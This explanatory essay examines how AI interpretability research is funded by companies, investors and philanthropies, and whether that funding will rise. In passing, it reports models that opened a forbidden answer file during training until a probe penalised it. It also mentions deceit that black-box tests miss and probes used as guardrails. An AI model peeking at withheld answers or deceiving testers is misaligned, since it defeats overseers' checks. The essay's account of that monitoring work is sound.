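# Funding for AI interpretability research: what drives it, and whether it is likely to rise

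## What interpretability research is, and what willingness to fund it means

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by what happens inside the model, not only by its inputs and outputs. The models are neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and much else. AI companies, venture investors, philanthropies and governments fund the work. Whether their support is likely to rise depends on how support is measured, because a funder can spend more on interpretability while making it a lower priority.

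### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A sentence or a picture enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the list by a table of stored numbers, called weights, applies a simple fixed rule to the result and passes a new list to the next layer. Researchers call these intermediate lists activations and each position in a list a neuron. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a person. It runs the network on many examples, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

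Chris Olah, who started one of the first systematic programmes of interpretability research, now works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he pointed out that people cannot write a program that classifies images, but they can train a network that does. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". The developer can print out every weight but lacks an explanation of what these numbers do.

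Even a very small network can solve a problem in a way people don't expect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that learned modular addition, the clock arithmetic in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Training produced a method built on Fourier transforms, which treat numbers as waves, rather than the adding and carrying a person might expect. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

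The obvious way to study a network is to examine it neuron by neuron, and this sometimes works. In an image model called CLIP, Olah and his colleagues found a neuron that responds to the colour yellow, to the written word "yellow" and to the word "lemon". But according to Amodei, most of the neurons that Anthropic examined in language models were a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept and using each neuron in many combinations. Not everyone still accepts this. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, argued in October 2026 that most neurons in large language models do have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the claim as important but found some of the excitement overdone.

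Testers can learn a good deal about a model through black-box methods, which involve asking it questions and studying its answers without examining its internals. Amodei objects that these methods are least reliable for detecting deceit, which testers most want to rule out. He compares them to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him.

### What the main techniques do

An older family of techniques explains one prediction at a time. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records how the model scores each one and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP, a related technique, divides the score among the inputs using a rule from game theory. Either might show the bank that existing debt contributed most to the refusal. For images, a saliency map highlights the pixels that most affected the answer. In their general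 form, LIME and SHAP work by varying inputs and observing outputs, so they fall outside the strict definition of interpretability above, although many people would include them. Including them makes estimates of interpretability funding larger.

Sharkey and colleagues also describe a tradition of building models that are interpretable by design, such as decision trees, in which a person can follow every branch. The techniques described below are for neural networks that were not designed to be interpretable.

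A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. If h is the list of activations at some layer, the commonest kind of probe computes

score = w·h + b

which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A score above some threshold means that the property is present. Researchers find w and b by running the model on examples that they have already labelled. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, gives a case. Goodfire set models a series of maths puzzles and gave them a file with the answers, along with an instruction not to open it. Under ordinary training the models learned to peek almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe to penalise the peeking during training.

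A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that, without careful experimental design, many probes in language research appeared to extract more from random numbers than from a trained network. This suggests that the results came from the probes' own training.

With a probe, the researcher has to name the property beforehand. A **sparse autoencoder** removes that requirement. It is a second, smaller network that splits a model's activity into separate features, meaning patterns of activity that each stand for something. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum:

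h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f gives the strength of that pattern on a given input. Training penalises both the error in the sum and the total size of the f's, so that nearly all of them are zero on any one input. A person or another AI system then reads the texts on which a pattern is strong and names it. Anthropic found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet this way, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. When researchers artificially strengthened a feature that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a probe's score because it shows that the pattern affects the model's behaviour.

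A **circuit** is a set of connected features that together carry out a computation. In Amodei's example, a model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". A researcher can test this explanation by suppressing the "Texas" feature and seeing whether the answer changes. Circuits are the main focus of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into parts and algorithms that a person can follow. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as dividing the network into parts, proposing what each part does and then testing the proposal.

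Researchers use labels in this field loosely, which affects any count of its funding. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of "mechanistic interpretability". The strictest covers only research that finds causal mechanisms between input and output, and a looser one covers any description of a model's internals. Another covers the work of one community of researchers, many of them concerned with AI safety, and the loosest covers all interpretability research. They add that researchers from the older language-processing tradition now have financial and social reasons to adopt the label. A funder's records could therefore show growth in mechanistic interpretability even if the same people were continuing the same projects.

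### Who pays, and what they buy

AI companies fund interpretability research mostly through salaries and computing time. Their managers decide how much to spend, and outsiders rarely see how they decide. Anthropic's legal form gives a hint. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the American public, describes a public benefit corporation. Anthropic must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty allows the company to fund research that does not pay for itself, but it does not require any particular amount. Amodei gives both public and commercial reasons for interpretability research. He wants it to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027, and he also hopes it will bring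 an advantage in industries where customers need explanations for decisions.

Companies also buy from outside firms. Anthropic took a small stake in Goodfire in 2025. In November 2026, Goodfire agreed to send researchers to work inside OpenAI to monitor models during training. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that the two companies had earlier discussed an outright purchase without agreeing on one.

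Venture investors buy equity, or part-ownership of a start-up, based on what they expect it to be worth later. When Lightspeed Venture Partners led Goodfire's first funding round in 2024, its partner Nnamdi Iregbulem spoke of a critical layer in the technology on which developers build AI products. Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) records that when the start-up raised money again in April 2025, Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures talked about helping enterprises understand and control their systems. Amodei, whose company joined the same round, talked about the responsible development of powerful AI. These press-release statements show what each investor wanted the public to hear, but they differ as one would expect between a fund and a laboratory.

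A start-up spends an investment over several years, and some of it goes on sales staff and offices rather than research. Its valuation is an even poorer measure of research spending, because it is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, and nobody has handed over most of that sum.

Philanthropies give grants to universities, non-profit groups and individual researchers and ask for no financial return. Their programme staff choose what to support, often after a request for proposals, a public call for projects on stated subjects. Some also want an overview of the field. For example, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put together the review by Sharkey and colleagues on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy.

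Governments can fund interpretability research through grants from science agencies, salaries for researchers at public institutes, and computing time for academics, all within budgets that a legislature has approved. They can also change what companies spend. Amodei proposes requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Such a rule would cost the state very little and might lead companies to spend a good deal more on interpretability.

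### Spending, share and willingness

"Funding" for a field can mean three things. Spending is the amount of money spent over a period, such as a year. Share is that amount divided by some larger budget. Willingness to fund is how much a funder would spend on interpretability for a given budget and supply of good projects. Full accounts are enough to calculate spending and share. Willingness is harder to determine because accounts only show what the funder spent with the budget and projects it had, not what it would have spent with others.

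An identity connects spending with the shares:

spending = total budget × share for safety and understanding × share of that for interpretability

Here is an invented payer over two years.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 ÷ Year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 100 | 300 | 3.00 |
| Share for safety and understanding | 5% | 4% | 0.80 |
| Share of that for interpretability | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |
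| Spending on interpretability | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| Interpretability's part of the whole budget | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.60 |

Spending on interpretability rises by 80% while its share of the total budget falls by 40%. Multiplied together, the two shares fall to 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 of their previous level, so spending rises if the budget grows by a factor of more than 1 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.67. Growth on that scale is ordinary for AI companies. *Leading AI companies*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the growth in spending on computing at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If a company's whole budget grew fourfold in a year, interpretability's share could fall by 70% and spending on it would still rise.

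The table doesn't show whether the invented payer's willingness changed. To find out, we would need to know what the payer would have spent in Year 2 with a budget of only 100 and the same projects on offer as in Year 1. If the answer is 1.0, willingness has not changed, and the payer is spending a smaller share of a larger budget on interpretability, as a household does with bread when its income rises. An answer of 0.6 would mean that willingness fell even though spending nearly doubled, while 1.3 would mean that it rose even though the share of the budget fell.

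Spending depends just as much on the supply of projects. If a philanthropy funds every good proposal it receives, and it receives ten one year and twenty of the same size the next, its spending will double even though its willingness to fund has not changed. Conversely, if a company's managers become keener on interpretability but cannot find anyone to hire, its spending will stay flat.

A prediction that funding will rise can mean more spending, a larger share, or a greater willingness to pay for the same projects on the same budget. Only the third is about funders' attitudes. For the hypothetical funder, spending rises, the share doesn't, and it is unclear whether willingness does. Higher spending is the easiest to predict correctly, because a growing industry can produce it without anyone changing their mind about the research.

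A claim about share also needs to specify the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports a figure for one week of the company's research and development computing. But Anthropic also uses much of its computing to serve customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, about two thirds or more went to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the two sources define research computing the same way, which is not certain, safety work used something like 4% of all the company's computing. Interpretability accounted for an unstated part of that.

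The identity works better for companies and philanthropies than for venture funds. A venture fund has no budget line for safety, so an analyst has to work out both shares afterwards from the companies it invested in.

### Hard cases

**A general grant to a training programme.** A philanthropy supports a programme for new AI safety researchers. Of its 60 students (again an invented number), 15 work on interpretability, though the terms of the grant do not mention the subject. It is reasonable to count a quarter of the grant as interpretability spending, because about a quarter of the money goes to that work. But the grant is very weak evidence that the funder is willing to fund interpretability, because the funder chose to train researchers, and the students and their supervisors chose the topics. If 30 of the 60 choose interpretability the following year, spending on it doubles without any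 decision by the funder. If the funder sees the new mix and renews the grant, that is slightly stronger evidence of willingness, though the funder may only like the programme.

Anthropic already uses probes as guardrails, according to Booth, to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. If a product team builds such a probe, it meets the looser of the technical definitions that Saphra and Wiegreffe list, because it takes the model's activations as input, but it doesn't meet the strict one about causes. Whether building it counts as research should depend on what the work produces. Finding out whether the activations carry a signal of misuse, and what else triggers that signal, produces knowledge about the model, so it should count as research. Running the finished probe on millions of conversations is an operating cost, much like running a spam filter. That cost is weak evidence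 of willingness to fund research, since a company that depends on probes has a reason to pay for better ones. But including it in research spending would make a rise in customer traffic look like a rise in research.

No budget line records the computing time that AI companies use for interpretability research. Their researchers run experiments on chips the company already rents, so there is no separate invoice. Epoch AI divides AI companies' spending into computing for research and development, computing for users, staff and, where the accounts leave one, a remainder, with no line for interpretability. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the final training runs for released models took less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing, so interpretability experiments share the rest with a great deal of unrelated work. Anthropic's filing doesn't show how much computing goes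 to interpretability either. Tom's Hardware notes that the company runs its computing as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split.

Companies could keep better records of how much computing goes to interpretability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* commits the company to publicly measuring three things, including how it allocates computing, and the 6% figure for safety comes from that work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every company log the chip-hours each job uses, then separate capabilities research from everything else. Such a log could easily include a tag for interpretability. Outsiders, meanwhile, rely on indirect measures. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of laboratories' publications into safety, capabilities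 and other. This method misses unpublished work and gives a paper that needed one laptop the same weight as a paper that needed a thousand chips.

Even if the computing hours were known, someone would still have to put a price on them. The rental cost is one answer, but Anthropic's filing describes customer demand that exceeds the computing available, so an hour given to a researcher is an hour the company cannot sell. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this kind of trade-off. A laboratory divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers, so any extra hour for safety has to come from one of the other two. Gan measures the loss in either case by the services customers go without. Taking an hour from customers reduces their service now, while taking one from capability research delays better models and the service those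 would have brought. On this view, an hour of scarce computing is stronger evidence of willingness to fund safety research than its rental price suggests, because managers give up revenue or faster progress on models to provide it.

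## Spending by AI companies, investors and philanthropies

Outsiders can follow grants and start-up investments more easily than research inside AI companies, because funders and recipients usually announce them. The public record of funding over time is therefore more complete for philanthropies and venture investors than for AI companies, which employ many of the field's researchers.

### Two calls for proposals

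Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, issued calls for AI safety proposals in 2021 and 2025. Both included interpretability, so they allow a rough comparison over time.

The earlier call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, closed in January 2022. Interpretability was one of its four research directions, alongside measuring risks, improving human feedback, and making AI truthful and honest. Applicants could request up to $1 million for projects lasting up to two years. Open Philanthropy wanted projects that matched small structures in a network to algorithms a person can follow, or that studied neurons responding to several unrelated things. It was particularly interested in extending such methods to larger models.

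The $1 million was a ceiling for each project, and the call set no separate amount for interpretability. Its terms are compatible with two grants at that ceiling, totaling $2 million, or twenty, totaling $20 million.

In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy planned to give $40 million across 21 areas of technical AI safety research, with substantially more available if it received enough good applications. The $40 million was therefore partly a guess about how many good applications would arrive.

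Open Philanthropy also marked its favourite areas with a star and those for which it would set a high bar with a dagger.

| Group of research areas | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 1 |
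| Total | 21 | 8 | 2 |

Most of the interpretability work falls under model transparency, which includes a third of the areas but only one of the eight favourites. Four of the favourites are in adversarial machine learning, in which one team tries to make a model break its rules and another tries to stop it.

Within model transparency, Open Philanthropy starred "applications of white-box techniques", meaning practical uses of methods that look inside a model, as its favourite area. In its full guide to the call, Open Philanthropy (2025) argues that a partial understanding of a network can still reduce risk, and that working on real tasks is a good way to improve the methods. But it thought that such applications had been limited so far and had rarely beaten black-box methods. For example, Durmus and colleagues tried to reduce a model's bias by adjusting features from a sparse autoencoder,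 and did no better than they could by rewording the prompt. Applicants in this area had to compare their technique with the strongest black-box alternative. The funder was therefore more guarded about interpretability than the star alone suggests, since it favoured research that would test whether interpretability is useful.

Five areas had no mark:

- Activation monitoring uses probes to catch harmful behaviour while a model is running. Open Philanthropy knew of no case in which probes had proved useful for realistic oversight. That was early 2025, and Anthropic has since started using them as guardrails.
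- Work on finding feature representations looks for the concepts that a network stores. The funder wanted alternatives to sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied approach, and preferred new ideas to small improvements.
- Toy models are very small networks that researchers build in order to study one puzzle at a time.
- Interpretability benchmarks are standard tasks for comparing methods.
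- Externalising reasoning means training a model to do more of its reasoning in written text, where people can read it.

Open Philanthropy set a high bar for one area, the design of more transparent architectures, or networks that are easier to interpret from the start. According to the guide, this topic has had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". Open Philanthropy also doubted its ability to tell good proposals from bad ones and expected some of the projects to cost too much. Applicants had to plan on eventually building a working language model, even if only a small one, and Open Philanthropy encouraged anyone with a second idea to submit that instead. The high bar partly reflects the funder's expertise, so a funder that employed specialists in architecture might have ranked the topic higher.

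One relevant favourite, using a model's internals to estimate how often the model will do something very rare, is outside the model transparency group. If a model misbehaves once in a billion conversations, testers are unlikely to find this by sampling, but they might be able to calculate the probability from the structure of its activations. The guide expresses enthusiasm only for work by researchers with a strong background in theory. If we count this area as interpretability and leave out externalised reasoning, which is about what a model writes, interpretability still has seven areas, but two of them are now favourites.

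The call did not divide the $40 million among research areas, so the amount meant for interpretability can only be estimated. An equal split would give the seven model transparency areas a third of the money, or $13.3 million. If each favourite instead received twice as much as an unmarked area and the two high-bar areas received nothing, model transparency would get 7 of 27 equal parts, or $10.4 million. Replacing externalised reasoning with the estimation of rare misbehaviour raises this to 8 parts, or $11.9 million. All three estimates depend on assumptions about how the funder would choose, and the actual grants could have been well above or below them.

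Interpretability made up a quarter of the funder's listed directions in 2021 and a third of its listed areas in 2025. This is weak evidence of growing interest, since the number of entries also depends on how finely the funder divided each subject. The funder's ranking is better evidence of what it wanted to pay for, and interpretability ranked lower than its number of entries would suggest.

### Grants to researchers and groups

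Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $737,000 over two years ($368,500 a year) for research that Atticus Geiger leads at the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group. Part of the money is for course materials on mechanistic interpretability and a mentorship programme, so less than the full amount goes to research. The teaching may still increase later spending, because more people will be able to write good proposals.

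A smaller philanthropic grant helped to start a company. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* records $195,000 in April 2023 for Rumbelow to found an organisation that would automate interpretability methods for many kinds of model. The money came through the Long-Term Future Fund, which the same team of grantmakers ran. Rumbelow planned to develop commercial applications that would pay for research in the long run, and later launched Leap Laboratories, an AI start-up. If the plan works, the research could continue without grants and would no longer appear in lists of them.

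Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside networks during training, began with a similar sum. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a grant of $143,000 in August 2023 from four regrantors, people Manifund trusts to give away some of its money. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calls this Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. The account appears in an appeal for donations, so Manifund benefits from publicising an early grant that was followed by a much larger one, but that is no particular reason to doubt the amount.

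It is unknown how the merged organisation will divide the $160 million between interpretability and other work, and this uncertainty is larger than all the other philanthropic figures combined. A tenth of the money would be $16 million, more than any of the estimates above for the whole 2025 call, and half would be $80 million. This one budget would be better evidence of whether philanthropic spending on interpretability rose in 2026 than a long list of small grants.

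### What philanthropies spend on AI safety as a whole

Coefficient Giving's largest totals cover AI safety in general. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), an online reference entry, puts the funder's 2023 spending on AI safety at about $46 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports a 2024 total of $168 million across technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field).

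The second figure is 3.7 times the first, but the budget could have grown much less than that. The first figure is money spent in a year, while the second is money committed, which may go out over several years and may cover categories that the first leaves out.

According to Longterm Wiki, which relies on an outside analysis, Coefficient Giving's recorded grants for technical AI safety came to $28 million in 2024, and 68% of that went to evaluations and benchmarking. This left about $9 million for all other technical research, including interpretability. Interpretability's part of the recorded grants could be larger only if some of the benchmarking grants also paid for it, as grants for interpretability benchmarks, one of the areas in the 2025 call, would. The difference between $28 million and $168 million probably comes from security, fieldbuilding and grants that the analysis didn't record.

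Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, though many of its causes are unrelated to AI. More than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, its main funder, and it aims to expand significantly again in 2026. It reports giving substantially more to AI and biosecurity and making decisions in those areas faster. It has also launched Project Tailwind to encourage more ambitious new AI safety initiatives. In terms of the identity in the previous section, the total budget has grown and the share for safety may well have grown too, but we cannot infer from either what share of safety money goes to interpretability.

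Other philanthropies are also expanding. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview, which directs money on behalf of donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. It also reports that the total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. Doubling that half-year increase of $177 million gives an annual estimate of $354 million, but this method works badly for philanthropy because a very large gift in one half of the year may not be repeated in the other. The bulletin also lists plans for 2026 of $100 million from Macroscopic Ventures and $20–40 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, though these plans are not limited to interpretability.

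Calls for proposals on interpretability alone are rarer. In *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, Schmidt Sciences offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for methods that detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. Open Philanthropy set the same $1 million maximum in 2021, but Schmidt projects can last three years instead of two.

### Investment in start-ups

Venture investment in interpretability is concentrated in Goodfire, a company founded in June 2024. It raised $7 million in its first round that August, according to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports that Menlo Ventures led the next round, of $50 million, in April 2025, joined by Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital and several other investors. The company planned to spend the money on research and on Ember, a product that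 gives customers direct access to features inside a model.

Goodfire then raised $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Lightspeed and Menlo invested again, and Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt also took part. If the valuation includes the new money, the investors bought 12% of the company.

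Goodfire's three rounds add up to $207 million, while Techmeme's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, citing Bloomberg, puts the total at $209 million. Rounding or a small unannounced investment could explain the difference. The February round was still Goodfire's latest in November 2026, although OpenAI had since discussed buying the company for more than $5 billion.

Goodfire says it will spend the $150 million on a platform for designing and monitoring models, work with partners on scientific discovery, and basic research into how networks function. It is also putting more effort into using interpretability during training. Some people in AI safety worry about this, because a method used to shape a model may no longer be an independent check on it. All of these activities draw on interpretability, but only part of the round counts as funding for basic research.

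Goodfire would spend $75 million a year if the money lasts two years, or $50 million a year if it lasts three. Either amount would be several times the estimated interpretability part of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, which may itself pay out over more than a year. Venture investors are therefore probably paying for more interpretability work each year at this one company than the call did across the entire academic and non-profit field, although some of their money goes toward a commercial product.

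A second start-up, Resect AI, raised $25 million in September 2026, half as much as Goodfire raised in its 2025 round. This suggests that investors are interested in more than one company, though two companies are still a small market.

The table sets out the main grants, calls and investments. It leaves out the annual totals for AI safety.

| Date | Payer | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
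| 2021–22 | Open Philanthropy | Open call | Up to $1 million per project | AI alignment; interpretability was one of four directions |
| April 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | Jessica Rumbelow | $195,000 | Starting an interpretability organisation |
| August 2023 | Regrantors at Manifund | Timaeus | $143,000 | Starting a research group |
| August 2024 | Lightspeed and others | Goodfire | $7 million | Seed investment |
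| Early 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Open call | $40 million planned | 21 areas of AI safety, about a third of them on interpretability |
| April 2025 | Menlo Ventures, Anthropic and others | Goodfire | $50 million | Research and the Ember platform |
| February 2026 | B Capital and others | Goodfire | $150 million | Platform, scientific discovery and basic research |
| 2026 | Schmidt Sciences | Open call | $300,000 to $1 million per project | Detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour |
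| By 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Timaeus and Resolution, merged | $160 million | AI safety; interpretability's part unknown |
| September 2026 | Investors | Resect AI | $25 million | Start-up investment |
| Two-year grant | Open Philanthropy | Atticus Geiger's group | $737,000 | Research, course materials and mentoring |

### How tallies go wrong

The amounts in the table total about $433 million, excluding the two calls that give only a figure per project, but not all of this pays for interpretability research. The 2025 call and the grant to Timaeus and Resolution account for $200 million, and they also pay for other kinds of safety research. Another $232 million is investment in start-ups, and only part of it pays for research. The remaining $1.1 million, about 0.25% of the total, consists of the grants to Rumbelow, Timaeus and Geiger's group, and includes some money for teaching.

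The sum also combines money already paid with money that a funder only planned to give. Adding more entries would soon lead to double counting. For example, the individual grants that Open Philanthropy made under its 2025 call would repeat dollars already listed for the call itself. Money that Longview directs can also be counted twice, since both Longview and the donor may report it.

Automated databases can misclassify grants badly. One online database gives a total of $111 million for interpretability, which includes grants for malaria and for treating parasites. That amount is believable for a fashionable field, so someone who saw only the total could easily miss the error. It looks suspicious, however, next to the $28 million that Longterm Wiki lists for all of Coefficient Giving's recorded technical safety grants in 2024, which is about a quarter as much. It makes sense to check the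 largest entries in such a database first, because they make up most of the total.

Longterm Wiki uses language models to compare its claims with their sources. In March 2026 one model rated the $46 million figure for 2023 as unverifiable, and in May a newer model confirmed the figure. Both checks concern whether the wiki's entry matches the page it cites, so they cannot establish whether that page was right, or whether its author counted the same kinds of grant as another author did for the following year.

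Titles and categories can also hide interpretability grants. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund files Rumbelow's grant under technical AI safety research, so a search by category would not identify it as interpretability. A search for the word "interpretability" would find it, but would miss a grant for research on probes whose title mentions only monitoring. These omissions lower the total, while the malaria grants raise it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

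### What AI companies spend

No audited figure for any AI company's spending on interpretability is public. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its research computing in one week, but that figure covers all safety research and leaves out salaries.

Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire, according to IT之家, which relays a report by The Information. This is one of the few exact sums that an AI company is known to have spent on interpretability outside the company. It made up 2% of Goodfire's $50 million round in 2025. It was also Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up, so it may have meant more to the company than the small amount suggests.

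OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Goodfire involves access to its models and staff, a kind of support that funding totals in dollars would not include. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what Goodfire and three other outside assessors may receive: model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training), source code, training data, and conversations with OpenAI's researchers. The article mentions no fee. This access is valuable to interpretability researchers, who cannot examine a private model without it. Providing it takes up OpenAI staff time and creates some risk of leaks.

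Analysts can try to get round the missing budgets by counting researchers. The calculation is

spending = number of researchers × (pay and overheads per person + computing per person)

Even an exact count of a laboratory's interpretability researchers would leave its spending on them uncertain, because the amount of computing they use could vary widely. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory has 50 such researchers and spends $1 million a year on pay and overheads for each. The team would cost $60 million a year if each researcher also used $200,000 of computing, and five times as much, $300 million, if each used $5 million. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders on the largest models could use close to $5 million each, while those who study toy models could use well under $200,000.

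Headcounts also depend on how a company defines its teams. An engineer who builds probes for a product may belong to a safeguards team, and an interpretability researcher may spend half the year helping to test a new model before its release. A reorganisation can double an interpretability team's headcount without changing anyone's work.

Movement between employers also makes it harder to measure how much the field has grown. Goodfire recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, led a research team at DeepMind before he joined. When a start-up hires a researcher from a laboratory, the field grows only if the laboratory hires a replacement. Otherwise, investors have paid to move a researcher from one employer to another. A record built from start-up announcements includes the hires but not the departures, so it can overstate the field's growth.

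### Level and share

These sums are tiny compared with the money going into AI companies. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Goodfire had raised $150 million a month earlier, or 0.12% of that amount. In November OpenAI raised about $11 billion more, at a valuation a thousand times Goodfire's.

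Nairametrics also lists $110 billion for OpenAI in February, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Adding the March figure of $122 billion to that valuation gives $852 billion, the valuation reported in March. The February and March figures are almost certainly two stages of one round, so adding them together would count the $110 billion twice and make interpretability's share look about half as large as it was.

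The comparison is also limited because it uses single funding rounds rather than annual spending. OpenAI has large revenues, so investors provide only part of its budget. The 0.12% excludes whatever OpenAI itself spends on interpretability.

Venture investment in interpretability has clearly risen. Goodfire's funding rounds tripled in size between April 2025 and February 2026, which is equivalent to growth by a factor of about 3.7 over a full year. According to Epoch AI, spending on computing grows threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. This comparison is thin evidence because it relies on one start-up, but it suggests that investment in interpretability has roughly kept pace with the industry.

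Philanthropic funding for AI safety has also grown, and interpretability has probably received more of it, at least because of the grant to Timaeus and Resolution. Interpretability's share may have risen, fallen or stayed flat, because the estimates for 2024 and 2025 overlap. In 2024 it received at most about a third of Coefficient Giving's recorded technical safety grants, and probably much less, because that third also included all other research except evaluations. Estimates for the 2025 call put it at 26% to 33% of the planned total.

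For AI companies, neither the level nor the share is known. The level has probably risen, given how fast their total budgets have grown.

That growth may not last. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion, amid concerns about whether such heavy investment in AI can continue. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that investors' sentiment had cooled in the previous month, and that some now valued Anthropic's planned share sale at about $1.5 trillion, down from an expected $2 trillion or so. If a company's budget grew by 50% in a year instead of tripling, cutting interpretability's share by one third would keep spending on it flat. If the budget tripled, that spending would still double after the same cut.

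## Whether networks can be understood, and how that belief steers money

Funders may give less to interpretability than they otherwise would because they doubt that it can succeed. A simple argument connects this doubt to the amount of money in the field:

1. Funders hold back because they doubt that researchers can explain how large networks work.
2. Demonstrations, meaning results that show a method working on a real model, reduce that doubt.
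3. Funding for interpretability therefore follows demonstrations.

If this is right, research results are a good guide to future funding. But some funders may hold back because they expect little benefit from understanding networks, and showing that the work is feasible would not change their minds. A result can also impress the people who set budgets but not specialists, or the reverse.

### How likely success has to be

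Suppose a philanthropy has $1 million to give. It could pay for an interpretability project that would bring benefits worth $50 million if it works and nothing if it fails. Its next-best grant would return $1.5 million. (All these figures are invented.) If p is the project's chance of success, the philanthropy should choose the project when

p × 50 > 1.5

which means when p is above 3%. A funder who thinks the project has a 95% chance of failing should still pay for it.

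The chance of success a project needs depends on the value of success and the return on the next-best grant as much as on the science. If the next-best grant returned $5 million, the project would need a 10% chance. If instead success were worth only $10 million, it would need 15%. So a funder may refuse work it thinks is feasible because it has better options.

Now take a sceptic who puts the chance of success at 2%. The project is worth 0.02 × 50 = $1 million to this funder, less than the $1.5 million from the alternative, so the sceptic turns it down. But suppose a test costing $0.1 million has a 20% chance of showing that the odds are really 10%, and otherwise shows that they are zero. After a good result the project is worth $5 million, and the sceptic switches to it. After a bad result the sceptic makes the other grant as planned. The test therefore gains

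0.2 × (5 − 1.5) = $0.7 million

before its own cost. At the alternative's rate of return, the $0.1 million would have brought $0.15 million elsewhere, so the sceptic comes out about $0.55 million ahead. The test would be worth buying at any price up to about $0.47 million.

All of this gain comes from the chance that the test changes the decision. If the best possible result raised the odds to only 2.5%, the sceptic would make the other grant anyway and the test would be worthless. It would also be worthless to an enthusiast whose estimate would stay above 3% whatever the result. Demonstrations should therefore have the most effect on funders close to their threshold, and we should expect even doubtful funders to make some small grants early. The 2023 grants to Timaeus and Jessica Rumbelow are about the right size to be tests of this kind, though we can't tell from them how doubtful the funders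 were.

### Whether success on small models carries over to large ones

Most demonstrations involve a small model or a small part of a large one. A funder has to judge whether the same methods will work on the models that matter, and researchers have disagreed about this for years.

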